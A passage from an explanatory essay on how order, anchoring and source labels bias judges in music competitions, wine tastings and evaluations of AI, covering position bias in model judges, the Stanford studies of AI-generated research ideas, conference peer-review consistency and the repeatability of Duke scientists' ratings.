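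Haan and colleagues also compared national finals that juries decided with finals that viewers decided. Playing order influenced both groups, but viewers more. The researchers argue that experts are therefore the better judges, whatever one thinks of their taste, because a randomly drawn order shouldn't affect a good judge. This argument is limited, since experts can resist an irrelevant influence and still value the wrong things in a song.

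Results from sport are mixed. *Start order and medal outcomes* (2026) found no significant link between starting order and final rank in men's gymnastics apparatus finals, although earlier research on women's finals found that execution scores rose by 0.01 to 0.03 points with each later start. *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores* found that scores fell as the competition went on. This is probably because divers attempt harder dives in later rounds and make more mistakes. Unless a lottery sets the order, changes in the performances can be mistaken for changes in the judging.

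Order can also change the strength of another bias. Figure skating judges tend to give extra points to skaters from their own country. *Taste or Strategy?* (2026) found that this bonus was smaller for skaters who started later, even in the first segment of a competition, where the order is random.

### Anchoring and its relatives

Several mental processes can cause an order effect, including anchoring. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes how people often estimate a number by starting from a value they already have and adjusting it, usually by too little. In one experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The number was irrelevant to the question, but the median estimate was 45 percent among people who saw the wheel stop at 65 and 25 percent among those who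 saw it stop at 10.

Suppose a judge would give a chatbot reply 5 out of 10 if they read nothing else. With anchoring, the judge sees that somebody else gave it an 8 and settles on 6. A contrast effect moves the score in the opposite direction, so after reading a superb reply, the judge gives this one a 4. With an expectation effect, the judge believes that an experienced therapist wrote the reply, reads a vague sentence as tactful, and gives it a 6. That belief changes how the judge reads the reply, whereas an anchor can shift the score without suggesting anything about the reply's quality.

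A single item can produce both anchoring and contrast. If a judge gives a superb reply a 9, that number may raise the next score, while the memory of the reply's prose may lower it. If the two effects cancel out, the judge will look unaffected. One way to separate them is to keep the replies in the same order and change only the earlier score that judges see.

The Brussels results can't show how much of the order effect is anchoring. Ginsburgh and Weyers point out that a judge's first grade influences the rest, because the judge can't change it later. If the first pianist gets a cautious 70 out of 100, the judge has room to grade better pianists higher. But unfamiliar music or an improving orchestra would produce the same pattern in the final ranks.

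Wine scores have a similar ambiguity. In one scoring system, a bronze medal requires 80 points, a silver 85 and a gold 90. Bodington describes data from 8,400 ratings in which scores cluster just below these thresholds, and treats the clusters as evidence of anchoring. But judges who had already decided that a wine didn't deserve gold, and wrote 89 to be kind, would create the same cluster just below 90.

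### Wine from New Jersey and pianists without sound

Robert Ashton's *Nothing Good Ever Came from New Jersey* (2014) studied how expectations affect people's enjoyment of wine. In two blind tastings, neither wine club members nor experienced wine professionals enjoyed Californian reds more than reds from New Jersey, a state with little reputation for wine. In a third tasting, Ashton told tasters that some of the wines came from New Jersey but not which ones. They gave lower enjoyment ratings to the wines they believed were from there.

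The blind tastings are good evidence that the two groups of wines were about equally enjoyable. The third leaves some doubt about cause and effect, because the tasters had to guess which wines came from New Jersey. Someone who disliked a wine for other reasons might have guessed New Jersey because of its reputation.

Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing the labels themselves. Philippe Masset, a researcher in Lausanne, ran three experiments in which 24 to 34 people tasted five wines blind. Some of the wines were identical, but the tasters couldn't tell. Information about ratings, prices or reputation changed what they expected of the wines. In Hennessey's collage experiment, the researchers also chose which judges would see a child's age beside an adult's work.

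Appearance can influence judges too. The psychologist Chia-Jung Tsay gave volunteers recordings of the three finalists from each of ten international competitions and asked them to pick the actual winner. According to The Strad, there were 1,164 volunteers, including novices and professional musicians. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) gives results for 103 of the professionals and for a later replication in which 104 people judged violin competitions.

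| What people saw or heard | Tsay's professionals | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 25.7% | 35.1% |
| Silent video | 47.0% | 50.5% |
| Video with sound | – | 38.0% |
| Guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% |

In Tsay's study, 82.3 percent of the professionals named sound as the important cue, but they did worse than chance with sound. In the replication, only the people who watched silent video clearly beat chance. Adding sound seems to have made people less accurate, perhaps because it distracted them from the visual cues that predicted the winner.

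These results don't prove that the original juries ignored the music. The task was to predict a jury's decision, and the jury had heard much more than was in the recordings. The finalists may also have been too close in musical quality to tell apart by sound in a short recording, which would leave stage presence as the best remaining clue. Whether rewarding stage presence is a bias depends on the purpose of the competition. It would be a bias in a contest for studio recordings, but a concert promoter might reasonably count stage presence as part of a good performance.

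### Labels and order when judging AI

People rate writing lower when they believe AI produced it. In a second part of their study of AI poetry, Porter and Machery varied what they told readers about who had written each poem. Readers rated a poem's overall quality about half a standard deviation lower when they thought it was by AI. Since readers otherwise preferred the AI poems, a study that labelled every poem truthfully would have underestimated how good readers found the AI poems without labels.

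Hiding the source of an entry can require hiding useful information. *RenCon 2025* (2026) reports on a contest for computer systems that turn a written score into an expressive musical performance. The organisers made the entries anonymous and withheld the technical reports, which could have revealed who built each system. The evaluators could therefore judge how the music sounded but not rate technical innovation. The organisers could have asked them to score the music first, then shown them the reports for a separate score.

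The same contest tried to prevent order effects by displaying the entries in floating windows, with no fixed sequence. Some evaluators found the windows hard to grab and keep track of. Letting evaluators choose their own order also doesn't randomize it, since most of them might start with the window at the top left.

Order affects model judges too. In the 2023 experiment that Huyen cites, GPT-4 changed its verdict on 35 percent of pairs when the answers swapped places. GPT-4 is now old, and newer models may do better, but a developer can test any judge the same way by running each comparison twice, once in each order.

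Suppose such a judge compares two chatbots, A and B, on 100 requests. It prefers A's reply on 40 requests and B's on 25, whatever the order. On the other 35, it picks whichever reply it reads first. A therefore wins 75 to 25 if its reply always comes first, but loses 60 to 40 if B's always does. Choosing the order at random for each request gives A 57.5 wins on average, though a typical run would differ from that by about 3. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results gives A exactly 57.5.

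Neither method improves the judge. Its verdicts on those 35 requests still don't indicate which reply is better, so the developer should report them as ties. The result would then be 40 wins for A, 25 for B and 35 ties, which also shows how often the judge couldn't decide.

A developer can use the same kind of swap to test a model judge for anchoring and expectation effects. For anchoring, the developer shows the judge a reply with an invented earlier score of 3, then shows it the identical reply in a new session with a score of 9. For expectations, the developer attributes the reply to a doctor in one session and to a chatbot in another. Since nothing else changes, a consistent difference in the judge's scores across many replies must come from the number or the attribution.

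### What each remedy can fix

In this table, a remedy removes a bias if it eliminates the cause. It averages out a bias if individual scores are still distorted but the distortions tend to cancel across judges or repeats.

| Remedy | Removes | Only averages out | Leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate random order for each judge | – | Order effects, including contrast and anchoring on earlier items | Expectations from labels |
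| Balanced order | Any constant advantage of a position, from the total | Effects of particular neighbours | Expectations from labels |
| Hidden source | Expectations from labels, if judges can't guess the source | – | Order effects |
| Separate session for each item | Contrast and anchoring between items | Changes in a judge's severity from day to day, if the judge scores the item several times | Expectations from labels |

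Randomizing the order works much better when each judge gets a separate order, as the poets who judged for Amabile did, than when all the judges share one, as the jurors in Brussels do. The lottery gives every pianist the same chance of a bad slot, but the pianist who draws it is still at a disadvantage.

In a balanced order, every item appears equally often in each position. Two replies need two comparisons. Twelve replies need at least 12 sequences, and one reply may still follow an unusually good one more often than the others do. Sawicki and colleagues ranked poems in random batches, which similarly spread out the effect of neighbouring poems because each poem appeared in about 17 batches alongside different poems.

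Hiding the source works only if judges can't recognise it. Removing the label would be enough for readers like those in Porter and Machery's study, who couldn't tell which poems were by AI, but editors who read AI prose every day may recognise its style without a label. A developer can ask judges to guess the source after scoring, then check whether those who guessed correctly scored differently from the rest.

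Separate sessions are easier to arrange for a model than for people. A model judge that starts a new session has no memory of the previous reply, so that reply can't influence its next score. People remember earlier replies, and if they score one reply a day, they may be harsher on some days than on others. Judges who see each reply alone also can't compare it with others, and Amabile's method depends on that comparison.

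## AI research ideas reviewed, then carried out, at Stanford

Hiding labels and shuffling the order can make a panel fairer, but neither shows whether the panel's favourites are good. Researchers can test a research idea by carrying it out. A group at Stanford University had experts rate ideas written by people and by a language model, then had other researchers carry out 43 of the ideas, spending about 100 hours on each.

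### Matching the ideas

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with language. Each proposed one new way of prompting language models, a kind of project that needs little computing power. They chose from seven topics, such as factual accuracy or computer code, and for each human idea an AI system generated one on the same topic. Without this matching, reviewers might have preferred one group's ideas because of their topics.

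The AI system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-2024 model that newer ones have since surpassed. It generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, but only about 200 of them weren't near-duplicates. The system ranked those by comparing them in pairs. The study tested the system's top-ranked ideas and a set that the study's first author chose from the same output.

The writers and the system filled in the same template, which included a step-by-step experiment plan. A language model then rewrote every proposal in one style, and the first author checked that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small test, experts tried to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones and were right half the time, no better than guessing.

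Seventy-nine experts then wrote 298 reviews, scoring the ideas from 1 to 10.

| Quality | Human ideas | AI ideas, system's picks | AI ideas, author's picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas' lead on novelty was statistically significant in all three of the study's main tests. Their feasibility scores were slightly lower, but that difference could be due to chance. Feasibility also made little difference to the reviewers' overall scores. Its correlation with them was only 0.10, compared with 0.73 for novelty and 0.85 for excitement.

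The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers came up with theirs on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their idea in the top 43 percent of those they had worked on before.

### How often expert reviewers agree

To measure agreement, Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers at random into two halves. They used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked how often the other half's scores sorted those ideas the same way. The two halves agreed 56.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. By the same measure, reviewers agreed 66.0 percent of the time on papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2021 and 71.9 percent on a set submitted to ICLR in 2024. Both are leading machine-learning conferences, whose reviewers can see the results of the experiments.

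The spread of the scores also suggests that reviewers could barely distinguish better human ideas from worse ones. Individual reviewers' overall scores for the human ideas had a standard deviation of 1.90. With about 2.4 reviews per idea, the ideas' average scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.22 even if all the ideas were equally good, and the actual figure was 1.16. For the system's picks, the averages varied slightly more than noise alone would predict, with a standard deviation of 1.34 instead of 1.14. Such data can still show a difference between groups of ideas, because each group's average draws on more than a hundred reviews.

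Conference reviewing itself sets a low standard for agreement. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how NeurIPS had two separate committees review each of 882 papers in 2021. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 23 percent of the papers. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have led them to disagree on 35 percent, so kappa was about 0.34. Each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. They agreed even less about which papers were best. One committee recommended 29 for a talk or other special attention and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

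NeurIPS had run a smaller version of this experiment in 2014. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, estimated that about half the variation in reviewers' scores, after correcting for how harshly each reviewer scored, came from opinions that the paper's other reviewers didn't share. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average scores of two groups of three such reviewers should correlate at 0.75, but the two committees' averages correlated at only 0.55. This may be because reviewers of the same paper discuss it, which brings their scores closer to each other but not to the other committee's. In 2021, the two committees reached opposite verdicts on 24 papers, even though each committee was unanimous. Amabile had her judges work alone to prevent agreement that comes from discussion.

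### Carrying out the ideas

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers turned the ideas into finished projects, 19 from human ideas and 24 from AI ones. Each researcher named preferred topics and received a random idea within them, without being told its source. They had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper. A new group of 58 experts then wrote 181 blind reviews of the papers and code. Because the ideas were assigned at random, early praise for an idea couldn't get it a better researcher, whereas a high rank in Brussels can lead to better concerts for a pianist.

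| Quality | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost between one and two points on each of the four questions. The human ideas lost about 0.6 points on the overall rating and hardly changed on the other questions. The AI ideas fell significantly further on all four, and went from scoring higher than the human ideas to scoring lower on each.

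The results show that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but not that the human ideas were better. When each idea counts once, the final differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance. When each review counts separately, the human ideas score significantly higher on every measure except novelty, but this overstates the evidence because four or five reviews describe the same project.

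Some of the fall may also be luck, because when scores are noisy, unusually high or low ones tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The AI ideas that researchers carried out had started with an average of 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for AI ideas in the original study. The human ideas had started at 4.83, compared with about 5.1. Measured from the original study's averages, the AI ideas fell by about 1.4 points and the human ideas by 0.3. That reduces the gap between the two falls from 1.8 points to about 1.1, which is still substantial.

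### What the first reviewers missed

The reviewers of the proposals had tended to overrate the AI ideas, and their comments suggest why. Many assumed that the method would work and judged how good the resulting paper would be. One wrote that an AI idea would be "a solid paper worthy of acceptance at any conference", provided the experiments succeeded. Reviewers of the finished projects could see that a method barely beat a simple alternative, cost too much to run, or had never been tested against a strong competitor.

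The drop in the AI ideas' novelty scores is harder to explain, since running an experiment doesn't make an idea less original. The reviewers may have marked disappointing projects down on every criterion, much as the crowd workers seem to have given poems they liked high marks on every criterion. A vague proposal may also have sounded more original than the method it became.

Within each group, the first scores hardly predicted the later ones, with correlations between −0.32 and 0.21 across the four questions. Because there were so few ideas, each correlation has a margin of error of at least 0.4, and noise in the first reviews would hide much of any real relationship. The correlations therefore can't show that the reviewers were looking for the wrong qualities, but they suggest that the first scores were a poor basis for choosing which particular idea to spend 100 hours on.

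The researchers made about three changes to each idea, but the rules let them change only the experimental details, not the method. The most awkward changes were to six AI ideas that had called for people to evaluate the results. The researchers used automatic scoring instead to save money and time, and one reviewer later complained about the lack of human evaluation. Si and colleagues found that the scores of AI ideas still fell significantly more than those of human ideas when they left these six out. A plan that is too expensive or slow to carry out is arguably a fault of the idea anyway, because the instructions had asked for projects that would fit into three months. Another AI idea relied on a dataset that didn't exist.

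The final scores aren't ground truth either, since they come from another panel of reviewers. Reviewers may hold a finished paper to a higher standard than a proposal, but that should lower the scores of both groups. The effectiveness score is the closest to an external check, because reviewers based it on measured results. The study also covers only ideas about prompting, and 23 of the 66 people who signed up to carry out a project didn't finish.

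### Predicting which method will win

Benchmarks, standard tests that give a numerical score, can replace the final panel in the comparison. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers and asked which had done better on most of the benchmarks the paper used. A pair might be two ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules, and the winner would be the one that succeeded more often on at least two of three benchmarks.

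Five experts in the relevant topic judged each of 45 NLP pairs. Their majority vote was right 48.9 percent of the time, which is about chance. Using only the best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, raised the human figure to 60.0 percent. A version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and connected to a paper search tool was right 64.4 percent of the time.

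The difference between the model's score and the majority vote's is only seven pairs, and a 95 percent interval around the model's score runs from about 50 to 77 percent. The full set of 1,585 pairs, from several branches of AI, gives better evidence of the model's skill. The model was right on 77 percent of those pairs.

Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1 percent of the time, which Wen and colleagues note is similar to agreement among conference reviewers. Five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69 percent of the time, because each person's vote counts towards it, so the experts agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Their judgments were also no more accurate than chance.

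The trained model was about as accurate when the newer method lost as when it won, so it wasn't always choosing the newer method. A model that did so might score well on such a test without understanding the methods, because researchers usually publish a new method when it beats the old ones. The trained model also did well on pairs that often misled the experts, in which the more mathematically complex method had failed.

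Without the extra training, leading models of the time scored close to 50 percent. That score may still reflect some skill, because the test counted an answer as wrong if it changed when the two methods swapped places. A model that guessed separately for each order would have scored 25 percent.

The trained model also judged 33 comparisons from the Stanford projects, each between a new idea and an existing method, and got 63.6 percent right. The answers were unpublished, so they can't have been in its training data. But if most of the new ideas failed, always picking the existing method would have scored well too. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to much smaller models, using results from public leaderboards.

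### Citations as a substitute for judges

Nearly every paper has a citation count, so citations can be used to compare work that benchmarks can't, such as a new theory and a new dataset. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact, and they measure impact in citations. They built about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and year in which one paper had far more citations, then trained models to pick the more cited one from the titles and abstracts. Their best model was right on 82.7 percent of 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7 percent before training. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 percent without special training.

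Tong and colleagues appeal to Hume's standard of taste, which relies on good judges, but a citation count includes everyone who cites a paper. Researchers cite work they have heard of, which favours fashionable topics and famous laboratories.

To test this objection, the researchers compared pairs of papers linked to the same faculty member and pairs on closely matched topics. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points, so fame and fashion can't explain all of the improvement. But the best model could also tell, with 86.3 percent accuracy, which of two papers had received more attention online. Tong and colleagues treat this as a sign that its judgment generalises, but a model that had only learned what gets noticed would do the same. Although reviewers follow fashions too, the model's 88.5 percent accuracy at predicting which paper ICLR reviewers scored higher is better evidence.

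*TastyBench* reached a much less favourable result with 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 were all poor at predicting which papers would gain citations fastest. The choice of papers may explain much of the difference. They all covered one narrow subject and had at least 20 citations each, whereas Tong and colleagues had picked pairs with a large gap in citations. *TastyBench* lists several weaknesses: citations may reflect a team's computing budget or prestige, papers with failed experiments are missing, and no people attempted the task.

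People might not have done any better. Cortes and Lawrence found almost no correlation (0.05) between the review scores of 414 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2014 and their citations seven years later. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to get more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones, which resembles Hodgson's finding about wine. Part of the contrast is expected, because accepted papers nearly all have high scores, so their scores differ less. Citations also don't measure some kinds of influence, such as use in industry.

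Developers have begun to use citations to train models as well as to test them. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, call citations a "noisy but scalable proxy" and reward a model for ideas that a second model predicts will be cited. Tong and colleagues did something similar, and a panel of three language models preferred the trained model's ideas to the original model's in about 80 percent of comparisons. Nobody carried out the ideas, and given the Stanford study's results, a panel's preference for untested proposals is weak evidence that they would work.

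### Review archives as an answer key

Conferences such as ICLR also publish their reviews, which gives researchers thousands of expert judgments to test models against. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the results from 1,099 ICLR submissions and asked 12 models whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. On average, the models approved 74 percent of the proposals that reviewers had considered unsound. When told to be strict, GPT-5.4 went from rejecting 65 percent of the unsound proposals to rejecting every proposal, sound or not. In terms of judge response theory, the instruction raised the model's severity without improving its discrimination.

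The original reviewers had seen the results, so they may have noticed flaws that weren't visible in the plan. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still approved 65 percent of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. This test is fairer, though only one researcher judged each proposal.

### Newer models and automatic experiments

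*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the closest recent counterpart to the first Stanford study, got the opposite result. Eleven experienced reviewers assessed 96 proposals by six newer models and 96 human papers from 2026, without being told which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI proposals scored 4 points lower than the human papers on presentation, 11 lower on overall rating and 20 lower on expected success.

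This doesn't show that AI ideas have got worse. Most of the human ideas in the 2024 study were fresh, while the human ideas here came from completed papers, and researchers abandon many failed ideas before writing them up. The reviewers also guessed that AI wrote 86 percent of the AI proposals and 39 percent of the human papers, so their expectations could have lowered the AI scores. The models included small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite rather than the leading companies' strongest. One of the six, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored higher than the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but lower on expected success.

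Zhong and colleagues also tried a check that needs no reviewers. They gave the models only literature from before 2026 and measured how often their proposals matched ideas that researchers later published. The proposals matched at about 18 percent of the rate at which the human papers matched one another. However, a match is a poor guide to quality, because Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings from the reviewers.

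*HindSight* (2026) uses a similar check and gives an idea no points if it matches no later paper. That would penalise a good idea that nobody else had thought of. In *IdeaTaste*, the reviewers expected the unmatched proposals to be less successful than the matched ones, which suggests that most weren't good ideas that others had overlooked. But the reviewers were again making predictions about untested ideas.

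In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a model's ideas into code and tests them on two problems in training language models. The system could carry out a large share of the ideas, so researchers could judge them by experimental results instead of relying on reviewers' scores to predict those results. When the researchers used the results to train the model that proposed the ideas, its average idea improved but its best ideas didn't, because it converged on simple ones. Rewarding each idea for its result favours safe proposals, but a laboratory may gain more from one excellent idea among many failures.

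## Scientists rating the same research idea twice at Duke

Few research ideas get the 100 hours of work that each one got in the Stanford study. Laboratories usually have to choose among proposals based on scientists' opinions, which might be different a month later. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested this with a blind repeat, as Hodgson had done with wine.

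The latest version of the paper covers 63 researchers from six Duke University departments, ranging from biomedical engineering to sociology. Twenty-one were faculty members, and the rest were postdoctoral fellows, graduate students or research staff. Each completed two surveys, a median of 23 days apart. Both surveys contained six AI-generated ideas and one human idea, in random order. The human idea came from a recent paper in the participant's field by somebody else, and a language model had summarised it in the same template as the AI ideas. The same human idea appeared in both surveys, and nobody told the participants that it would.

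### What one scientist's change of score can show

Participants rated each idea's overall quality from 0 to 10. For the repeated idea, the ICC between the two surveys was 0.586, with a 95 percent interval from 0.348 to 0.759. Zhang and colleagues call this moderate repeatability.

Even that ICC may overstate how well the scientists distinguished between ideas. Each participant had only one repeated idea, so the ICC can't separate differences between ideas from differences between people. If one scientist gave every idea an 8 and another gave every idea a 4, the ICC would rise even though neither had told any ideas apart.

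The ICC can also be converted into points on the scale. *How much habituation is enough?*, a paper on measurement in behavioural research, gives the formulas:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − ICC)

minimal detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × standard error of measurement

The standard error of measurement is the typical random error in one score, which was 1.585 points here. The √2 accounts for error in both scores, and the 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95 percent. Multiplying the three gives about 4.4 points.

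A scientist who changes a rating from 4 to 7 may have changed their mind, but ordinary inconsistency could also produce a 3-point change. A change from 3 to 8 is probably too large to come from inconsistency alone. If the first rating was 6, it can't rise enough for the change to be detectable, because the scale stops at 10.

The formula counts every change between the surveys as error, even if the scientist sensibly reconsidered after reading a new paper. An opinion may therefore have changed even if the two ratings differ by less than 4.4 points, and a larger difference doesn't show why it changed.

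Participants also scored each idea on eight dimensions. The table gives their repeatability as a weighted kappa.

| Dimension | What it measures | Weighted kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | Whether the idea is socially, legally and politically acceptable | 0.63 | 0.38 to 0.78 |
| Originality | How rare and ingenious it is | 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.77 |
| Paradigm relatedness | How far it departs from the field's usual concepts and methods | 0.56 | 0.41 to 0.69 |
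| Effectiveness | Whether it would solve the problem | 0.54 | 0.33 to 0.71 |
| Implementability | How easily someone could carry it out | 0.52 | 0.24 to 0.74 |
| Applicability | Whether it addresses the stated problem | 0.42 | 0.17 to 0.65 |
| Implicational explicitness | Whether it links the action to an expected result | 0.29 | 0.01 to 0.52 |
| Clarity | How clear the wording is | 0.28 | 0.02 to 0.54 |

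The scientists rated originality more consistently than clarity. A language model had written up all the ideas in the same format, so they may have been about equally clear, which would lower kappa for clarity. Clarity and implicational explicitness were also the only dimensions rated on three-point scales; the others had four points.

### Whether the scientists became more generous

Individual scores can go up and down without changing the average. Drift is a shift in the whole group's standard, such as everyone becoming more generous. In an earlier version of the paper, with 57 participants, the repeated idea's average score rose by a statistically significant 0.61 points. In the latest version, the rise is 0.44 points (95 percent interval −0.12 to 1.01) and is no longer statistically significant. Chance alone would produce a change at least that large about one time in eight.

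The result also depends on which participants the analysis includes. Leaving out the participant whose score changed most reduces the rise to 0.31 points and increases the ICC to 0.67. To make that much difference, that person's score must have risen by 8 or 9 points. A stricter rule that excludes three people gives a rise of 0.48 points, which is significant. The ICCs are higher partly because the screening removes people for being inconsistent.

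The title's claim that judgment "drifts" therefore goes further than the evidence for a shared change in standards. The evidence that individual scientists are inconsistent is much stronger. If the changes in their ratings roughly follow a bell curve, about a third of the scientists changed their rating by 2 points or more.

The scientists' priorities seem to have been steadier than their scores. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each dimension contributed to the overall score and found no significant change in these weights between surveys. Suppose a scientist weighs originality and effectiveness equally and first rates an idea 8 and 4 out of 10, for an overall score of 6. Three weeks later, the same scientist rates it 5 and 3, for an overall score of 4. The scientist's view of the idea has changed, but the two dimensions still count equally. The study could have missed a small change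 in the weights, and it did not measure changes over years.

Unlike at the Queen Elisabeth Competition, neither the repeated idea's position in the survey nor the quality of the ideas before it significantly predicted its score. The estimate for the preceding ideas was −0.41, which suggested a contrast effect, with lower scores after better ideas, but its interval ran from −0.97 to 0.16. The analysis also adjusted for a summary of the participant's eight dimension scores for the repeated idea. If a very good idea just before it had lowered those scores as well as the overall score, the adjustment would have hidden part of the effect.

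### Tuning a model judge and correcting for drift

OpenAI's GPT-4o generated 100 ideas for each participant by combining a recent paper by the participant or their adviser with a highly cited paper from the same or another department. A model judge scored the ideas on the eight dimensions and combined the scores using preset weights, with originality and paradigm relatedness together making up half the total. The judge's top six went into the first survey. Between the surveys, Zhang and colleagues tuned the judge to the scientists' ratings.

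The researchers then adjusted the judge's dimension scores to match the human ones and calculated new weights that best predicted the human overall scores. The tuned judge rescored the same 100 ideas and chose six for the second survey. On average, participants rated these 0.29 points higher than the first six.

A developer might report that as an improvement. But if the scientists had become more generous, they would have given higher scores to ideas of the same quality. The repeated idea provides a way to correct for this, because its text didn't change. Here is how the correction works with invented numbers:

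| | First survey | Second survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ideas, average score | 5.2 | 6.0 | +0.8 |
| Repeated human idea, average score | 6.1 | 6.7 | +0.6 |

The AI ideas gained 0.8 points, but an idea that stayed the same gained 0.6, so only 0.2 points of that gain is evidence of better ideas. Economists call this comparison a difference-in-differences.

In the actual study, ratings rose by 0.29 for the AI ideas and by 0.44 for the repeated idea. Subtracting the second rise from the first gives about −0.16 when calculated from unrounded figures, so the apparent gain disappeared. The same subtraction gave −0.33 for the 57 participants in the earlier version.

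Tuning may still have worked, since the corrected figure's interval runs from −0.77 to 0.45 and so includes improvements larger than the original 0.29. The correction subtracts a rise in the repeated idea's rating that may be due to chance, so it must be averaged over many people. If a single scientist lowered their rating of the repeated idea from 7 to 4, subtracting that change would add 3 points to the AI ideas' gain.

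The correction also assumes that any drift affects the AI ideas and the repeated idea equally. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity might have changed the ratings. If people liked the human idea more on a second reading, its rise shouldn't count against ideas they were reading for the first time.

However, an average of 2.78 of the six AI ideas in the second set had also appeared in the first survey. Among the ideas that appeared only once, those in the second set scored 0.57 points higher than those in the first before the correction and 0.12 higher after it. By rough arithmetic, the AI ideas that appeared twice must have kept about the same average score. If the scientists had become more generous in general, those scores should have risen too, though the numbers are too noisy to rule out that explanation.

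Another weakness of the tuning is that it used ratings from 41 faculty members, while two-thirds of the people who completed both surveys weren't faculty. The judge may have learned the professors' standard and then used it to choose ideas mostly for their students and staff.

Tuning raised the correlation between the judge's scores and the first survey's ratings from 0.19 to 0.32, but the tuned judge did worse on the second survey. A plausible reason is that the second survey contained only the ideas the tuned judge had scored highest, which left smaller differences to detect. The judge had also learned from the first survey's ratings, which gave it an advantage there. A uniform rise in generosity can't explain the worse result, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change a correlation.

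A developer could avoid most of these problems by putting the original judge's choices and the tuned judge's choices in the same survey, without labels. Any change in how generously the scientists score would then affect both sets equally and wouldn't need to be subtracted. If the rounds have to be separate, repeating several items would be better than repeating one. Four repeated items per person would halve the part of the uncertainty that comes from inconsistent scoring, if the errors are independent. Zhang and colleagues repeated only one item to keep the survey short enough for busy scientists to finish.

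### Training on a single round of ratings

Developers usually train models on ratings that people gave only once. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that most datasets of human preferences contain too few repeated ratings to show how stable the ratings are. In one dataset with repeats, a person scored the same routine chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

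Random inconsistency does less damage to training than such examples suggest, because a model can learn what thousands of ratings have in common. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses related to their own papers, and collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings. A model trained on those ratings predicted scientists' preferences better than reviewers agreed with one another.

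More data doesn't help if inconsistent raters also lean in one direction. In a dataset on harmful requests, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters rated harm about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests. The consistent raters weren't necessarily right, since anyone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent.

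Some systems learn one person's taste, so they can't average over many raters. In *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral researchers each rated 2,000 research ideas. A separate model learned each researcher's preferences and then stayed fixed while it trained an idea generator. The researchers preferred their own generator's ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 and 17 of 30 comparisons, and luck could explain either result. *TIGER* leaves preferences that change over time to future work. The steady weights at Duke suggest that a fixed model of someone's priorities could remain useful for at least a few weeks.

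A second round of ratings also shows how well a model could be expected to do. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies to their own questions and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They chose the same reply 68 percent of the time. They did so 73.9 percent of the time when they had first called one reply much better, but only 58.6 percent when they had called it slightly better. The researchers therefore used only the strong preferences to train and test their model, which predicted 72.8 percent of them. That is about as good as could be expected, since people repeated their own strong preferences at about the same rate, but it applies only to these easier cases.

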